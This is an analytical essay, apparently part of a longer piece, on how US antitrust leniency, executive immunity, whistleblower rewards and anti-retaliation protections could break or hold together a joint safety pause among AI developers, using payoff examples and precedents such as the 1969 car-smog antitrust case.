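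A rise in the risk of detection can break the pause even when reporting is costly. Suppose reporting would cost each of the two developers 3, so that the pause normally holds. Then an unexpected event, perhaps a subpoena or an embarrassing document in a private lawsuit, doubles the chance of detection to 0.2 for one year. Staying is now worth about 34.6 and leaving silently is worth 34, so without leniency the pause would survive the year. But leaving and reporting is still worth 35, because the payoff to a company with leniency doesn't depend on how strong the case is, so the pause breaks even though the developers value it as much as before.

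A pause that lasted several years would probably go through at least one such period, for example if the officials responsible for antitrust changed or a plaintiff obtained internal messages. Members could expect the pause to fail in its worst year even if they had good reason to trust one another in an average year.

Harrington identifies three effects of a more generous program, and they do not all point the same way.

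- The deviator amnesty effect is the saving for a firm that cheats and reports at the same time. It makes leaving more attractive, as it did for the two developers.
- The cartel amnesty effect works in the other direction. Members know that they may one day use the program themselves, so the expected cost of staying in the cartel falls.
- The race to the courthouse effect makes staying less attractive. A more generous program means that a weaker case is enough to make all the members run to the authority at once, and since only one of them can win, most pay the full penalty.

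Leniency normally benefits a firm that cheats and reports more than a firm that stays in the agreement. A firm that cheats and reports today is the only applicant, so it gets the whole benefit immediately. A firm that stays may never need the program, and if it does, the other members will be applying too, so in a four-member agreement it would have only a one-in-four chance of being first.

When leniency is generous, only the deviator and cartel amnesty effects operate, so more leniency weakens the cartel. When leniency is mild, a cheating firm would not apply for it, and the result depends on whether the race effect outweighs the cartel amnesty effect. Harrington found a case in which waiving 43 percent of the penalty broke up cartels better than waiving all of it, but the difference was tiny, and he called the example extreme. In 27 more natural combinations of values, waiving the whole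 penalty always worked best. He also found that an authority should give leniency only to the first firm, because this rewards a cheating firm without reducing the penalty for firms that go on colluding. The American program waives the whole criminal penalty, and only for the first firm. If a pause were a crime, it would therefore face a program close to the one Harrington found most effective at breaking up cartels.

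### The fear of coming second

This example leaves out the value of the pause and counts only the penalties, to show how strong the fear of a rival's report could be. The full penalty is still 20, the chance of detection is 0.1, and a company with leniency still pays 3.

If both developers stay silent, each expects to lose 0.1 × 20 = 2. If one reports, it loses 3 and the other loses 20. If both report at the same time, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to lose (3 + 20) / 2 = 11.5.

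| A developer's choice | If its rival stays silent | If its rival reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Loses 2 | Loses 20 |
| Report | Loses 3 | Loses 11.5 |

A developer should stay silent if it is sure its rival will, and report if it is sure its rival will report. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Mutual silence and mutual reporting are both stable, but mutual silence is much better for both developers.

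Which outcome they reach depends on trust. Let q be one developer's estimate of the chance that the other will report. Staying silent then costs it 2 + 18q on average and reporting costs 3 + 8.5q, so reporting is better whenever q is above 1 / 9.5, or about 11 percent. The threshold is this low because reporting unnecessarily costs a developer only 1 more than staying silent, while staying silent when the other reports costs it 8.5 more than reporting.

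Only a developer that was very confident in its rival would stay silent on these terms. If it thought its rival was as likely to report as to stay silent, it would expect to lose 11 by staying silent and 7.25 by reporting. Spagnolo uses a comparison of this kind, which game theorists call risk dominance, to explain why prosecutors talk about breakdowns of trust in cartels. A member that doubts its partner enough has reason to report, even without evidence of betrayal.

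Leniency would more easily break a pause with more members. *Buist v. Anthropic* names four companies. If four companies were in a pause and each was equally likely to report, independently of the others, a company would do better by reporting once it put each rival's chance of reporting at just under 4 percent. If all four reported at once, each would expect to lose 15.75 instead of 11.5.

These thresholds are too low for a developer that values the pause itself, because reporting would also end it. In the full example, with a reporting cost of 3, staying is worth 37.1 if the rival stays too, and leaving and reporting is worth 35 if the rival does neither. If a developer gets 6 in the year its rival leaves, leaving and reporting becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival will do the same passes about 20 percent. That is roughly twice the earlier thresholds, but still fairly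 low.

An investigation can make reporting the better choice even for a developer that trusts its rival to stay silent. If the chance of conviction without a confession rises above 15 percent, the expected loss from staying silent exceeds 3, the loss from being the only one to report. Each developer then does better by reporting, whatever the other does. Harrington shows that enough leniency can turn the coordination game into this prisoner's dilemma. When the chance crosses 15 percent, each developer's expected loss jumps from 3 to 11.5, because both now report and only one can be first. Developers that foresaw this race might decide the pause was not worth joining.

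The authority may not need a strong case. Harrington assumes that the firms know how strong the case is, but in *Prosecution and Leniency Programs* (Sauvagnat, 2010) only the authority knows. A developer that receives a subpoena has to guess whether prosecutors have found something and how nervous its rivals have become. Its lawyers might well advise it to assume the worst about both.

The American procedure encourages developers to contact the Antitrust Division as a precaution, because a marker can hold a developer's place as first in line for leniency before it has decided to confess. Members of a well-designed pause could inspect one another's data centers, but they could not see who had contacted the Division.

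### Reporting to hold back a rival

Some companies might report to weaken the others. Spagnolo describes a 2001 model by Ellis and Wilson in which a firm reports its cartel to raise its rivals' costs. The rivals pay fines and their managers may go to prison, so the firm that reported is stronger when competition resumes.

This motive could be strong in a race to build the most capable models, where a few months may matter a great deal. In the example with a reporting cost of 3, reporting is worth only about 2.1 less than staying, so a company that valued its rivals' legal troubles at more than that would report. A company that had fallen behind and had little hope of catching up by its own efforts might do this. Other members would have to consider whether such a company had joined the pause in good faith.

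The motive to report has limits. A developer that reports gives private plaintiffs evidence about its own conduct and loses the trust of companies it may later need to cooperate with on safety. It would also have to believe that prosecutors would act quickly enough to slow its rivals.

### Leniency and useful cooperation

Ellis and Wilson were writing about firms that harm their customers, whereas members of a pause would say they were protecting the public. But nothing in the theory makes leniency weaker against an agreement that does some good, because a developer responds to the penalties it expects, whether or not it deserves them.

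Pavlova and Shastitko's *Leniency programs and socially beneficial cooperation* comes closest to modeling this problem. It extends Motta and Polo's model to include socially beneficial cooperation between firms, which the authority can mistake for a cartel. Some cooperating firms then falsely confess when an investigation starts, because accepting leniency is safer than defending themselves, and their cooperation ends. Others foresee this danger and never begin to cooperate. A few switch to real collusion, because they risk punishment anyway and may as well collect a cartel's profits.

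The article includes a Russian example. In 2009 Toyota Bank wanted to lend money to car buyers but did not yet have a license to take deposits from individuals. Bank Uralsib agreed to open accounts for the borrowers and handle their repayments, and promised not to recommend its own loans to people buying Toyotas from official dealers. The competition authority decided that the agreement was anticompetitive. Both banks pleaded guilty, applied for leniency and removed the offending clause. Three years later the authority challenged a similar agreement between Uralsib and Volkswagen's bank, and those banks went to court instead of confessing. Leniency plausibly discouraged Toyota Bank and Uralsib from defending an agreement that may have been useful, though two cases cannot prove it.

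Pavlova and Shastitko's model probably overstates the danger leniency poses to an American pause, because it assumes that the authority treats any confession as proof of a violation and waives the fine for every company that confesses. The Antitrust Division does neither. Their most relevant finding is that leniency can prevent useful agreements from forming as well as break existing ones. If a pause never began because every developer's lawyers warned that a rival might report it, there would be no collapse or leniency application to observe, and the program's effect would be almost impossible to detect.

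### When the threat to report could hold a pause together

*Self-Defeating Antitrust Laws* (Spagnolo, 2000) argues that leniency can also have the opposite effect, enabling firms to collude where they otherwise could not. Companies that rig a single auction and never expect to meet again cannot threaten a cheat with a price war, because there will be no later sales to compete for. Without a leniency program, they could not credibly threaten to report the cheat either, since they would be confessing to their own crime. With a program, reporting may be the safest thing for them to do once someone has cheated, and because each company knows this, each keeps its promise.

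Spagnolo describes the same mechanism in bribery. An official and a businessman who deal only once have no future business to protect, but whoever performs first can threaten to report the other for failing to reciprocate, so the information each has about the other serves as a hostage. Ellis and Wilson found a related effect in cartels, where leniency stabilized the ones it failed to deter because a member that cheated could expect its partners to report it.

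Members of a pause might find such a threat useful because ordinary retaliation would be weak if one large training run could give a cheat a decisive lead. By the time the others responded, they might have lost the race. In the two-developer example, suppose a silent leaver could be certain that its rival would notice and report it within the year. The leaver would pay 20 instead of an expected 2, so leaving silently would be worth 18 instead of 36. With a reporting cost of 3, its best alternative to staying would then be to leave and report, which is worth 35. Staying would beat that by about 2.1, compared with 1.1 without a leniency program, so leniency would make the pause somewhat stronger.

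This works only if the rival would want to carry out the threat. It would lose 3 by reporting but expect to lose only 2 by keeping quiet, so on the basic numbers it would not report. It would report if the cheating had made detection more likely, or if it now thought the cheat was more than 11 percent likely to report first. The second condition seems easy to meet, because a company that has just discovered a broken promise will not trust its partner much.

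A harder requirement is that a member that cheats must not be able to report first. In the auctions that Spagnolo studied, procurement rules help by making the buyer cancel the result and hold the auction again if the authority learns that companies rigged the bidding. A company that undercuts its partners and then reports them therefore loses the contract it cheated to win. But an AI developer that finished a forbidden training run and then reported the pause could normally keep the model. To copy the auction rule, the members or a government would need some way to stop the developer from using it.

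The threat to report cheating would probably also fail to deter small violations. Spagnolo notes that it tends not to work in ordinary markets with many small buyers, where a firm can cheat just a little and leave its partners enough profit that they prefer not to report it. A developer could likewise slightly exceed a limit on computing power. Its rivals would have to either tolerate this or end the whole pause, and they would probably tolerate it, at least the first time. The threat would be more useful against a large, easily recognized violation, such as releasing a model that the members had agreed to withhold. Even then, it would deter only a developer that wanted to stay on good terms with the others, since one ready to end the pause could call the Division before the release.

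## The case that leniency has little hold on an open safety pause

Economists who model leniency assume a cartel that is secret and criminal. A pause announced by AI developers would not be secret, and prosecutors might not treat it as criminal. The models could therefore be right about price fixing even if leniency would have little effect on a pause. No American court or agency appears to have applied the leniency conditions to an agreement of this kind, so the best available evidence is the wording of the conditions and the Justice Department's treatment of similar agreements.

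### Whether prosecutors would charge a pause as a crime

Leniency helps only a company that prosecutors might charge. The Department of Justice wrote its leniency policy for price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation, and the policy does not mention agreements to limit output. The omission proves little, because companies usually limit output to raise prices. In the 1990s its Antitrust Division won convictions of executives at companies that made lysine, an animal feed additive, and that had fixed prices and divided up sales volumes. A pause that left prices alone would be a much less familiar case.

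If prosecutors did treat a pause as a crime, they would not have to show that it had worked. Under a Justice Department manual that Felstead (2025) quotes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the agreement itself is the crime, so developers could commit it by signing, even if none of them ever stopped a training run.

The two Supreme Court decisions that make a pause hard to defend were civil cases, so they do not show that prosecutors would bring criminal charges over one. *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, which warned about output limits, was brought on behalf of two universities, and in *Professional Engineers* the government asked only for an injunction. A court that followed *Professional Engineers* could reject the safety justification and order the developers to end the pause without any criminal case, in which event leniency would have played no part in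 ending it.

Felstead finds some basis in *NCAA* for avoiding per se treatment. Courts may hesitate to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of agreement, or when an industry cannot offer its product at all unless competitors agree on some restraints. Inexperience fits a pause well, although the Court mentioned it in *NCAA* only to say that its decision did not rest on it. The need for restraints fits a sports league better than AI developers, who can release models without their rivals' consent.

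David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, is more confident that a pause could be lawful. According to the French technology site Clubic, he wrote on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. That doctrine lets competitors restrict one another if the restriction is secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. For example, two developers might build a shared test for hacking ability and agree that neither will release a model until it passes, so that the delay serves the test. A simple agreement to stop training for six months would be harder to tie to a joint project, and Clubic considers the argument much weaker when the pause is the core of the agreement. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks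 the developers made this problem worse by calling for a slowdown when they could have emphasized joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow from them.

Lawrence's claim about output would be difficult to prove, because nobody can measure the output that an averted catastrophe would have destroyed. But leniency would be irrelevant if his argument persuaded prosecutors that the pause belongs in a civil case, even if a court would reject it.

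The Division's staff manual has long listed reasons not to prosecute an agreement even if it looks per se illegal. They include unsettled case law, truly novel issues of law or fact, and clear evidence that the companies did not appreciate the consequences of their actions. A safety pause would raise the first two as clearly as almost any agreement. The third would help less, since Amodei publicly asked for a waiver, which shows that he knew of the legal danger.

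The Division could still change its mind despite this guidance. In 2010 it brought a civil case against Google, Apple and four other technology companies over agreements not to recruit one another's employees. In 2016 it announced that it would prosecute such agreements as crimes, and in 2021 it began to do so. It lost the no-poaching cases that went to trial in the next few years, but executives had by then faced the possibility of prison. Members of a pause would also have to consider the politics. Clubic reports that President Trump claimed considerable power over AI companies under criminal law, and that his adviser David Sacks called their request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel.

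The two-developer example shows roughly how likely a conviction must be before leniency matters. The penalty was 20, reporting meant a loss of 3, and each developer assumed that a report by its rival would lead to its own conviction. But prosecutors might decline the case or lose it, even with an insider's help. If the chance of conviction after a report is below 3 / 20, or 15 percent, a developer expects to lose less by staying silent even if it is certain its rival will report, so the fear of coming second gives it no reason to report.

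### The automobile smog case

The closest American precedent is the car exhaust case that the Justice Department brought against the carmakers in January 1969. The carmakers had agreed in 1953 to research air pollution together, and they later licensed their patents to one another. TIME noted when the suit was filed that the federal government had encouraged such cooperation.

The department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of using the arrangement to hold back pollution controls. One device, which cost buyers $5 to $10, fed unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine. The companies allegedly agreed to wait a year longer than necessary to install it. Executives also allegedly claimed that new exhaust controls were "technologically impossible" for all 1966 models, then introduced them after outside companies had developed similar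 devices. The carmakers denied any wrongdoing.

The suit was civil and asked only for an injunction. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment, according to the judge's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969, affirmed 1970). The parties settled after eight months of negotiation, and the judge approved a consent decree that October. The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court had still heard no testimony and made no findings of fact when it entered a *Modified Final Judgment* (1982).

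The department came close to treating the agreement as a crime. Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*, a popular history, recounts that the lawyers handling the case wanted an indictment and that a 1968 memorandum recommended criminal proceedings. The department chose a civil suit instead. Four judges who might have heard the case strongly opposed criminal penalties in antitrust cases, and the department's policy was to bring criminal charges only for price fixing and other traditional offenses. The grand jury's foreman believed the jurors would have indicted if the department had asked.

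This history makes a criminal case against a safety pause look less likely. If officials would not prosecute companies accused of delaying a safety technology, they might be even less willing to prosecute companies that slowed down for safety. But the carmakers' agreement was milder in one respect, because they went on selling cars. Members of a pause would hold back the product itself, which is closer to an ordinary output limit. The decision not to prosecute the carmakers is also a weak guide to what today's officials would do. It was a single decision, made against the advice of the lawyers on the case. Antitrust crimes were then, in 1969, misdemeanors with a maximum of one year in prison, and the United States had no leniency program until 1978.

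### What an insider could add to a published agreement

The Division offers leniency in return for information it does not have, and members of a public pause would have less of it to offer. Suppose four developers publish a signed agreement not to train any model above a certain amount of computing power. Even if the agreement were a crime, none of them could expect Type A leniency, the more predictable kind, once they had announced the pause. Type A leniency requires the Division to have no information about the conduct from any other source, with no exception for public announcements.

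Type B leniency would remain possible only while the Division lacked evidence likely to convict the applicant. If such a pause is clearly a crime, the signed text may be enough to convict all four developers, in which case none of them would qualify. If the law is unclear, prosecutors lack a legal rule, which a witness cannot provide.

An insider could still help prosecutors, who must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. The insider might have messages in which executives welcomed the pause because it would let them raise prices or keep a new competitor from catching up. Such messages would badly damage the safety defense and make a novel case look more like an ordinary antitrust case. An insider could also supply proof that the companies had made commitments to one another if the public record consists only of speeches and endorsements, as it largely did when the plaintiffs filed *Buist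 v. Anthropic*.

A secret side agreement would give the members much more to reveal. Suppose the four developers also privately agree not to cut subscription prices during the pause. The Division doesn't know about this agreement, so the first developer to report it might get Type A leniency if the Division treats it as a separate conspiracy. If the Division considers it part of the pause, that developer would need Type B leniency, but it could probably meet the evidence test because the published text would not prove the price agreement.

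The table assumes that the Division regards the conduct as criminal and that the applicant meets the other conditions.

| What the members have done | Type A leniency | Type B leniency | What an insider could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published the whole agreement | Unavailable | Doubtful, because the text may already be enough to convict | Evidence of motive |
| Announced a pause but kept some terms private | Unavailable for the announced terms | Possible | The private terms, and proof of commitment |
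| Announced a pause and secretly agreed on prices | Possible for the price agreement, if it is a separate conspiracy | Possible | Nearly all the evidence about prices |
| Kept the whole pause secret | Possible until the Division hears of it | Possible after that | Nearly all the evidence |

The smog case shows that companies can hide a lot behind a public agreement. The carmakers' joint research was public, and in 1964 S. Smith Griswold, a Los Angeles pollution official, inferred from its poor results that it served to stop any carmaker from breaking ranks. To examine what the companies had agreed in private, the government still needed a long investigation involving many witnesses and what the judge called "a tremendous amount of evidentiary material". Ford might have saved the government much of this work by coming forward. According to Pop History Dig, the other carmakers had rebuked Ford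 in 1957 for boasting to the press about its own exhaust device.

Members of a pause might also find it hard to avoid private terms. They would have to decide together what counts as a training run, which exceptions to allow and when to lift the limit, and some of those discussions could easily stray into prices or customers. Under the Division's Leniency Plus policy, a company that is too late to get leniency for one cartel can get it for reporting a second, along with a larger reduction in its fine for the first. If the Division investigated a pause, the members' lawyers would therefore have good reason to look for anything else they could report.

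### The deadline for reporting a pause that the board approved

The duty to report promptly might protect an open pause more than the rules about evidence do. In an ordinary cartel, that duty may begin years after the conduct did, because the board and lawyers do not know about the conduct until then. The board, lawyers and chief executive would decide on a joint pause themselves, so they would know about it from the start. A developer that kept the pause for a year before reporting it would have trouble showing that it had reported promptly.

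If the Division read the condition this way, leniency would threaten a pause mainly in its first weeks or months. After that, no member could count on leniency, so each could worry less that another would report the pause. This would weaken the mechanism in Harrington's model, in which a cartel can break up years after it began because the case against it has grown stronger. Members of an old pause might see the case against them grow stronger and still have little to gain by reporting first.

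A late applicant could argue that it always knew about the agreement but discovered a crime only when new guidance or a court ruling changed its lawyers' view. The Division's published answers refer to learning of the conduct, which counts against this argument. But the Division judges promptness case by case and might be generous to a witness it needed. The clock would also start later for a secret side agreement among middle managers, since the board and lawyers might not learn of it for years.

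### A developer that proposed the pause

Anthropic called for a pause before its rivals did, but that probably would not disqualify it from leniency as the "originator" of any agreement that followed. The Division applies that bar only to a single ringleader, and publishing an essay in favor of a pause is different from organizing one.

If several developers negotiated the terms, none of them would clearly be the originator, even if one of them suggested the idea first. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work points toward shared responsibility. The bar would be a bigger problem for a developer that drafted the agreement alone, recruited the others and ran it.

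Excluding such a developer from leniency could make a two-member pause more stable. In the two-developer coordination game, each developer's main reason to report was the fear that its rival would report first. A rival that cannot get leniency has much less reason to report, so the eligible developer can stay silent with more confidence. Excluding one developer would help a four-member pause less, because the other three could still race one another to report.

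### The cost of confessing to conduct that may be lawful

A developer that qualified for leniency might still not want it, because it would have to confess to a crime. It could not credibly admit a criminal conspiracy to prosecutors and then argue in civil court that the pause was lawful. That defense might be a good one, whereas a company caught fixing prices usually has no good defense to give up.

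The carmakers in the smog case refused to settle if they had to admit liability. Several states, cities and counties wanted the settlement to include such an admission, known as an "asphalt clause", which they could use in their own suits for treble damages. Under the Clayton Act, private plaintiffs can use a judgment that the government wins as initial proof of a violation, but they cannot use a consent decree as such proof. A leniency applicant has to make the kind of admission that the carmakers refused to make.

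The private suits that followed mostly failed, but the courts did not cite the lack of an admission as the reason. By 1973, when the court considered the claims for injunctions in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, both sides agreed that the decree had effectively prohibited the carmakers' conduct, but the plaintiffs also wanted the companies to help clean the air. Pop History Dig reports that an appeals court ruled out damages and that a trial judge then dismissed 34 of 38 cases because he did not think antitrust law gave him the power to make carmakers solve the smog problem. Subscribers who say they paid too much for AI products have a more conventional antitrust claim, so a confession could harm an AI developer more than it would have harmed the carmakers.

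Suppose a pause cost subscribers $1 billion and the four developers in it had equal sales. If they fought a damages suit and lost, they would owe $3 billion after trebling, or $750 million each if they split it equally. A leniency recipient that cooperated with the plaintiffs would owe only $250 million, but it would be almost certain to pay. Considering civil damages alone, a developer should confess only if it thinks its chance of losing in court is above one in three. A price fixer would often put the chance higher than that, while a developer with a respectable safety defense might put it lower.

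Joint liability could reverse this result. If the plaintiffs could collect the whole $3 billion from one developer, confessing would be cheaper for that developer if its chance of losing exceeded about 8 percent. The threat of prison would lower the threshold further. But a strong defense both raises the cost of confessing and lowers the chance of conviction. In the two-developer example, if the cost of reporting rose from 3 to 10, the fear of a rival's report would matter only if the chance of conviction after that report exceeded 50 percent, instead of 15 percent.

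### Why legal doubt might still lead to an early report

A developer can ask for a marker without confessing, which weakens the argument about the downsides of seeking leniency. It needs only some evidence of a crime. The less certain its lawyers are that the pause was lawful, the more useful a marker becomes. The duty to report promptly is another reason to ask early.

Even if the Division extended the marker, the courts might take years to decide whether a safety pause is legal, and the developer would probably have to confess or give up its place in line well before then. Its request for a marker would also alert the Division that a member's own lawyers saw signs of a crime, which could prompt an investigation.

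Reassurance from current officials may not remove the fear of prosecution either. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges after a conspiracy ends, long enough for a new administration to take a different view. Even an investigation that finds nothing can be a heavy burden. Clubic describes a possible years-long inquiry in which the companies produce millions of pages of documents and investigators seize the devices of several hundred employees. A leniency applicant would have to cooperate with much the same inquiry, but would know it was unlikely to face charges.

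### Civil cases that could end a pause without leniency

The FTC or private plaintiffs can bring a civil suit even if no one treats the pause as a crime, so the threat of an injunction or treble damages could end a pause even if no member ever considered going to prosecutors. State attorneys general could also sue, and Felstead points out that they do not have to follow federal officials who decide to leave a pause alone.

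Private litigation can also create a race like the one leniency creates. Plaintiffs in cartel class actions often let the first defendant to settle pay less in return for help against the others, who stay liable for the rest of the trebled loss. A member of a pause could take such a deal without the Division's approval, and usually without admitting wrongdoing. A developer that believed the pause was lawful but no longer trusted its partners might prefer this to leniency.

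The pressure to settle first is probably weaker than the pressure to win leniency. A civil defendant does not face prison, and a plaintiff can settle with several defendants, whereas the Division grants leniency to only one company per conspiracy. A developer also has little reason to settle early if it expects the court to dismiss the case. If the court did not dismiss *Buist*, each of the four defendants would have to consider whether another might settle first.

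## Immunity for executives and rewards for employees who report

Economic models of leniency usually treat a company as one decision-maker. But shareholders bear the cost of a fine, while an executive convicted over the same agreement may go to prison. An executive who negotiated a pause could therefore want to report it even if the board would rather keep quiet. Any employee who knew about the pause could also contact the Antitrust Division without the board's consent.

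The Antitrust Division deliberately puts pressure on individuals. The Department of Justice tells its prosecutors that punishing individuals, including with prison, is the most effective deterrent to antitrust crime, and prosecutors typically ask for prison after a conviction.

An executive could not rely on a lawyer's approval either. Daniel Glad, then the Division's acting head of criminal enforcement, said in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that legal advice is no defense to a criminal charge under the Sherman Act. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant meant to do what the agreement involved, not that the defendant knew it was a crime. Two months earlier, the Division had agreed not to prosecute a company whose lawyers had wrongly approved an agreement, but the settlement recorded that their advice was no defense. Consulting a lawyer in good faith beforehand can still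 influence whether prosecutors bring charges, so members of a pause would be wise to do it.

### Who a company's leniency protects

Type A leniency, for companies that report before the Division has heard of the conduct, also protects their current directors, officers and employees who cooperate throughout the investigation. Under the Division's model letters, cooperating means handing over documents, answering prosecutors' questions truthfully and testifying if asked.

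Under Type B leniency, prosecutors choose which people to protect. Anyone who wants protection must admit wrongdoing and cooperate in a way that advances the investigation. The Division used to protect the executives of Type B applicants routinely, according to the National Law Review, but it later changed its published answers to let it exclude current staff it considered "highly culpable". In a pause, such staff would probably be the people who negotiated it. If the pause were partly public, Type B might be the only leniency available. Some executives would then probably advise the board against applying, because the company could go free while they were charged.

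Neither type automatically protects former employees, although an applicant must use its best efforts to get them to cooperate. Suppose a research director helps arrange a pause at one developer and then joins another company. If the first developer wins leniency, the director has no automatic protection, and former colleagues will describe the director's role to prosecutors. The director therefore has good reason to report to the Division before the old employer does. AI researchers change jobs often, so a long pause could leave several people in this position.

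Being the second company to come forward is often worse for the executives than for the company. The company can bargain for a smaller fine, but outside the leniency program the Antitrust Division protects individuals in a corporate settlement only in extraordinary circumstances and with its head's personal written approval.

### How an executive can report before the company

An executive who does not trust the company to report in time can apply for leniency alone. The Division introduced individual leniency in 1994, a year after it revised the corporate policy. The conditions resemble those for Type A leniency, including full cooperation and a bar on anyone who coerced others or was clearly the leader or originator.

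The individual policy, however, does not require applicants to report promptly after discovering the conduct. A developer that had kept a private pause for a year might therefore have lost its chance of leniency, while one of its executives could still qualify.

*Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program* describes the policy as intentionally creating "potential friction" between a company and its culpable employees. If an executive reports first, the Division has another source, so the company can no longer get Type A leniency and the executive's colleagues lose the automatic protection that comes with it. If the company reports first, the executive can no longer get individual leniency but may not need it, because Type A leniency would cover a current executive who cooperates. An executive who expects the board to report quickly can therefore wait, but one who expects it to delay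 or to blame the people who ran the pause has reason to report first.

The executive can probably apply sooner than the company, which usually has to consult its lawyers and board before asking for a marker. But a public announcement of the pause would rule out individual leniency, just as it would rule out Type A. After that, prosecutors would decide case by case whether to offer immunity or a non-prosecution agreement to an individual.

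### The Whistleblower Rewards Program

An employee who has no reason to fear prosecution gains little from leniency. On 8 July 2025 the Justice Department announced that the Antitrust Division, in partnership with the Postal Service, would also pay people for reporting antitrust crimes. To qualify, a person must voluntarily provide original information that leads to criminal fines or other recoveries of at least $1 million. Rewards are normally 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, but payment is at the Division's discretion, according to the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* page.

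People who took part in the crime can also receive a reward, unless they coerced someone else or were clearly the leader or originator. Employees can first report anonymously through a lawyer, and several people can share a reward (Krotoski and Sidhu, 2025, *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era*). A reward does not bring immunity, so a participant who fears prosecution also has to seek leniency.

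The Division paid its first reward in January 2026, in a case about used cars. EBLOCK, which runs online vehicle auctions, had bought another auction platform in 2020. Employees there were sharing confidential bids with a second company, agreeing on the most that either side would offer, and placing fake bids to raise prices. EBLOCK did not stop the bid rigging immediately, and it lasted until February 2022. After a whistleblower reported it, EBLOCK agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. The whistleblower received $1 million, or 30.5 percent of the fine. This is slightly above the normal range, perhaps because the Division wanted a round number.

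When the program began, Holland & Knight (2025) described it as requiring both a criminal conviction and a fine of at least $1 million. The company in this case had a deferred prosecution agreement, which is not a conviction, so the Division evidently does not require one.

Glad said the program added "a second race" to the one between companies, because insiders were now racing their own employers. The Daily Journal's *DOJ antitrust official warns AI pricing systems could trigger criminal collusion cases* (2026) dates his speech to 14 May. He told the lawyers in his audience that a company could lose its chance of leniency while its general counsel was still scheduling the next meeting. He was still citing the EBLOCK reward as his example, which suggests that the program was affecting lawyers' advice more than the number of rewards. Arnold & Porter's *Check Is in the Mail* (2026) reports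 that the Division had spoken of a "frenzy" of potential whistleblowers, but some of the people who make contact may not have useful evidence.

Glad was talking about software that competitors use to set prices. He pointed out that engineers, data scientists and product managers may all know how such software works, whereas only a few sales executives might know about a traditional cartel. The comparison fits a pause less well because an engineer who builds a pricing tool can see competitors' data going into it, but an engineer who shuts down a training run may see nothing that comes from a competitor. The shutdown would look the same if the company had lawfully decided to pause on its own.

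### What counts as a connection to the Postal Service

The program has to involve the Postal Service because it relies on a law that lets the Postal Service pay for information about violations of the postal laws. The Division used this law to offer rewards without asking Congress for a new one. The crime must affect the Postal Service, its revenues or its property.

In July 2025, Holland & Knight thought it unclear how directly a crime had to involve the Postal Service's own purchasing. The EBLOCK case suggests that the link can be indirect. The scheme involved online car auctions, and the chief postal inspector cited the fact that participants had mailed some documents that supported it. Arnold & Porter expected officials to interpret the requirement broadly to attract more reports.

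Developers would probably arrange a pause through calls and electronic messages, so there might be no mailed documents. If one developer mailed a signed copy of the agreement to a rival, an employee would have a link to the Postal Service much like the one in the EBLOCK case. A bill mailed to a subscriber would be a weaker link, since it would not help the developers carry out the pause. The link would be stronger if the Postal Service paid for an AI product that the pause made worse. Developers could avoid using the mail more easily than they could avoid having the Postal Service as a customer.

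An employee would have trouble knowing in advance whether the Division would accept any of these links. The EBLOCK case settled, so no judge decided whether a few mailed documents were enough.

The need for a criminal fine is probably a bigger obstacle. If the Division treated the pause as a civil matter and obtained only an order to end it, there would be no fine from which to pay a reward. An employee's chance of a reward, like a company's need for leniency, therefore depends on whether prosecutors would treat the pause as a crime.

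### Protection against retaliation

An employee who reports may also fear dismissal. In 2020 Congress passed a law that forbids employers to dismiss, demote, threaten or otherwise punish an employee or contractor for reporting a suspected antitrust crime to the federal government, or to a supervisor or someone else in the company with authority to investigate. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates complaints under the law and provides its text in *Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act (CAARA)*. The law does not mention reports to journalists, state attorneys general or the other members of a pause.

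The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act protects an employee who wrongly but reasonably believes that the conduct is a crime, but not one who reports a purely civil violation. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 (CAARA)* (2025) tells investigators to judge the belief by the employee's training and experience. An engineer who had read that agreements to limit output are illegal might reasonably think a pause was criminal, while an antitrust lawyer would be expected to know how uncertain that is. The guide's list of antitrust crimes covers price fixing, bid rigging, market allocation and agreements about workers, but not agreements to slow research, so an employer would have grounds to dispute the employee's claim.

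The law also does not protect anyone who "planned and initiated" the violation. Leniency excludes only a single ringleader, so two executives who planned a pause together might both be eligible for it but have no legal protection if their employers dismissed them for reporting.

An employee has 180 days from the retaliation to complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not decided within 180 days, the employee can sue in federal court. A successful employee can get the job back, along with lost pay, interest and legal costs, but a court cannot make former colleagues trust the employee again. The National Law Review points out that the law does not forbid employers from requiring arbitration. An employment contract could therefore keep the dispute out of court.

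The Division promises in the Justice Department's *Confidentiality* notice not to reveal a whistleblower's identity publicly, with exceptions for law enforcement and court proceedings. Even so, if only five people at a developer knew the terms of a pause, the other four might quickly guess who had reported it.

A developer that used a strict non-disclosure agreement to prevent reports could jeopardize its own leniency. The Justice Department and OSHA warned of this in January 2025, adding that such agreements could also count against a company when prosecutors decided on charges and sentencing recommendations. The department has since archived the statement, but the anti-retaliation law remains in force and leniency still requires full cooperation. Developers that wanted to keep the technical details of a pause confidential would therefore be wise to state that employees may report suspected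 crimes.

### A policy chief, a research lead and an engineer

Suppose two developers privately agree that for a year neither will use more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. At one of them, the policy chief negotiated the terms with a counterpart at the other. The research lead canceled a training run and joins monthly calls in which the companies compare their use of computing power. An engineer shut down the run and saw an internal message that the rival was holding back too. The Division knows nothing about the agreement.

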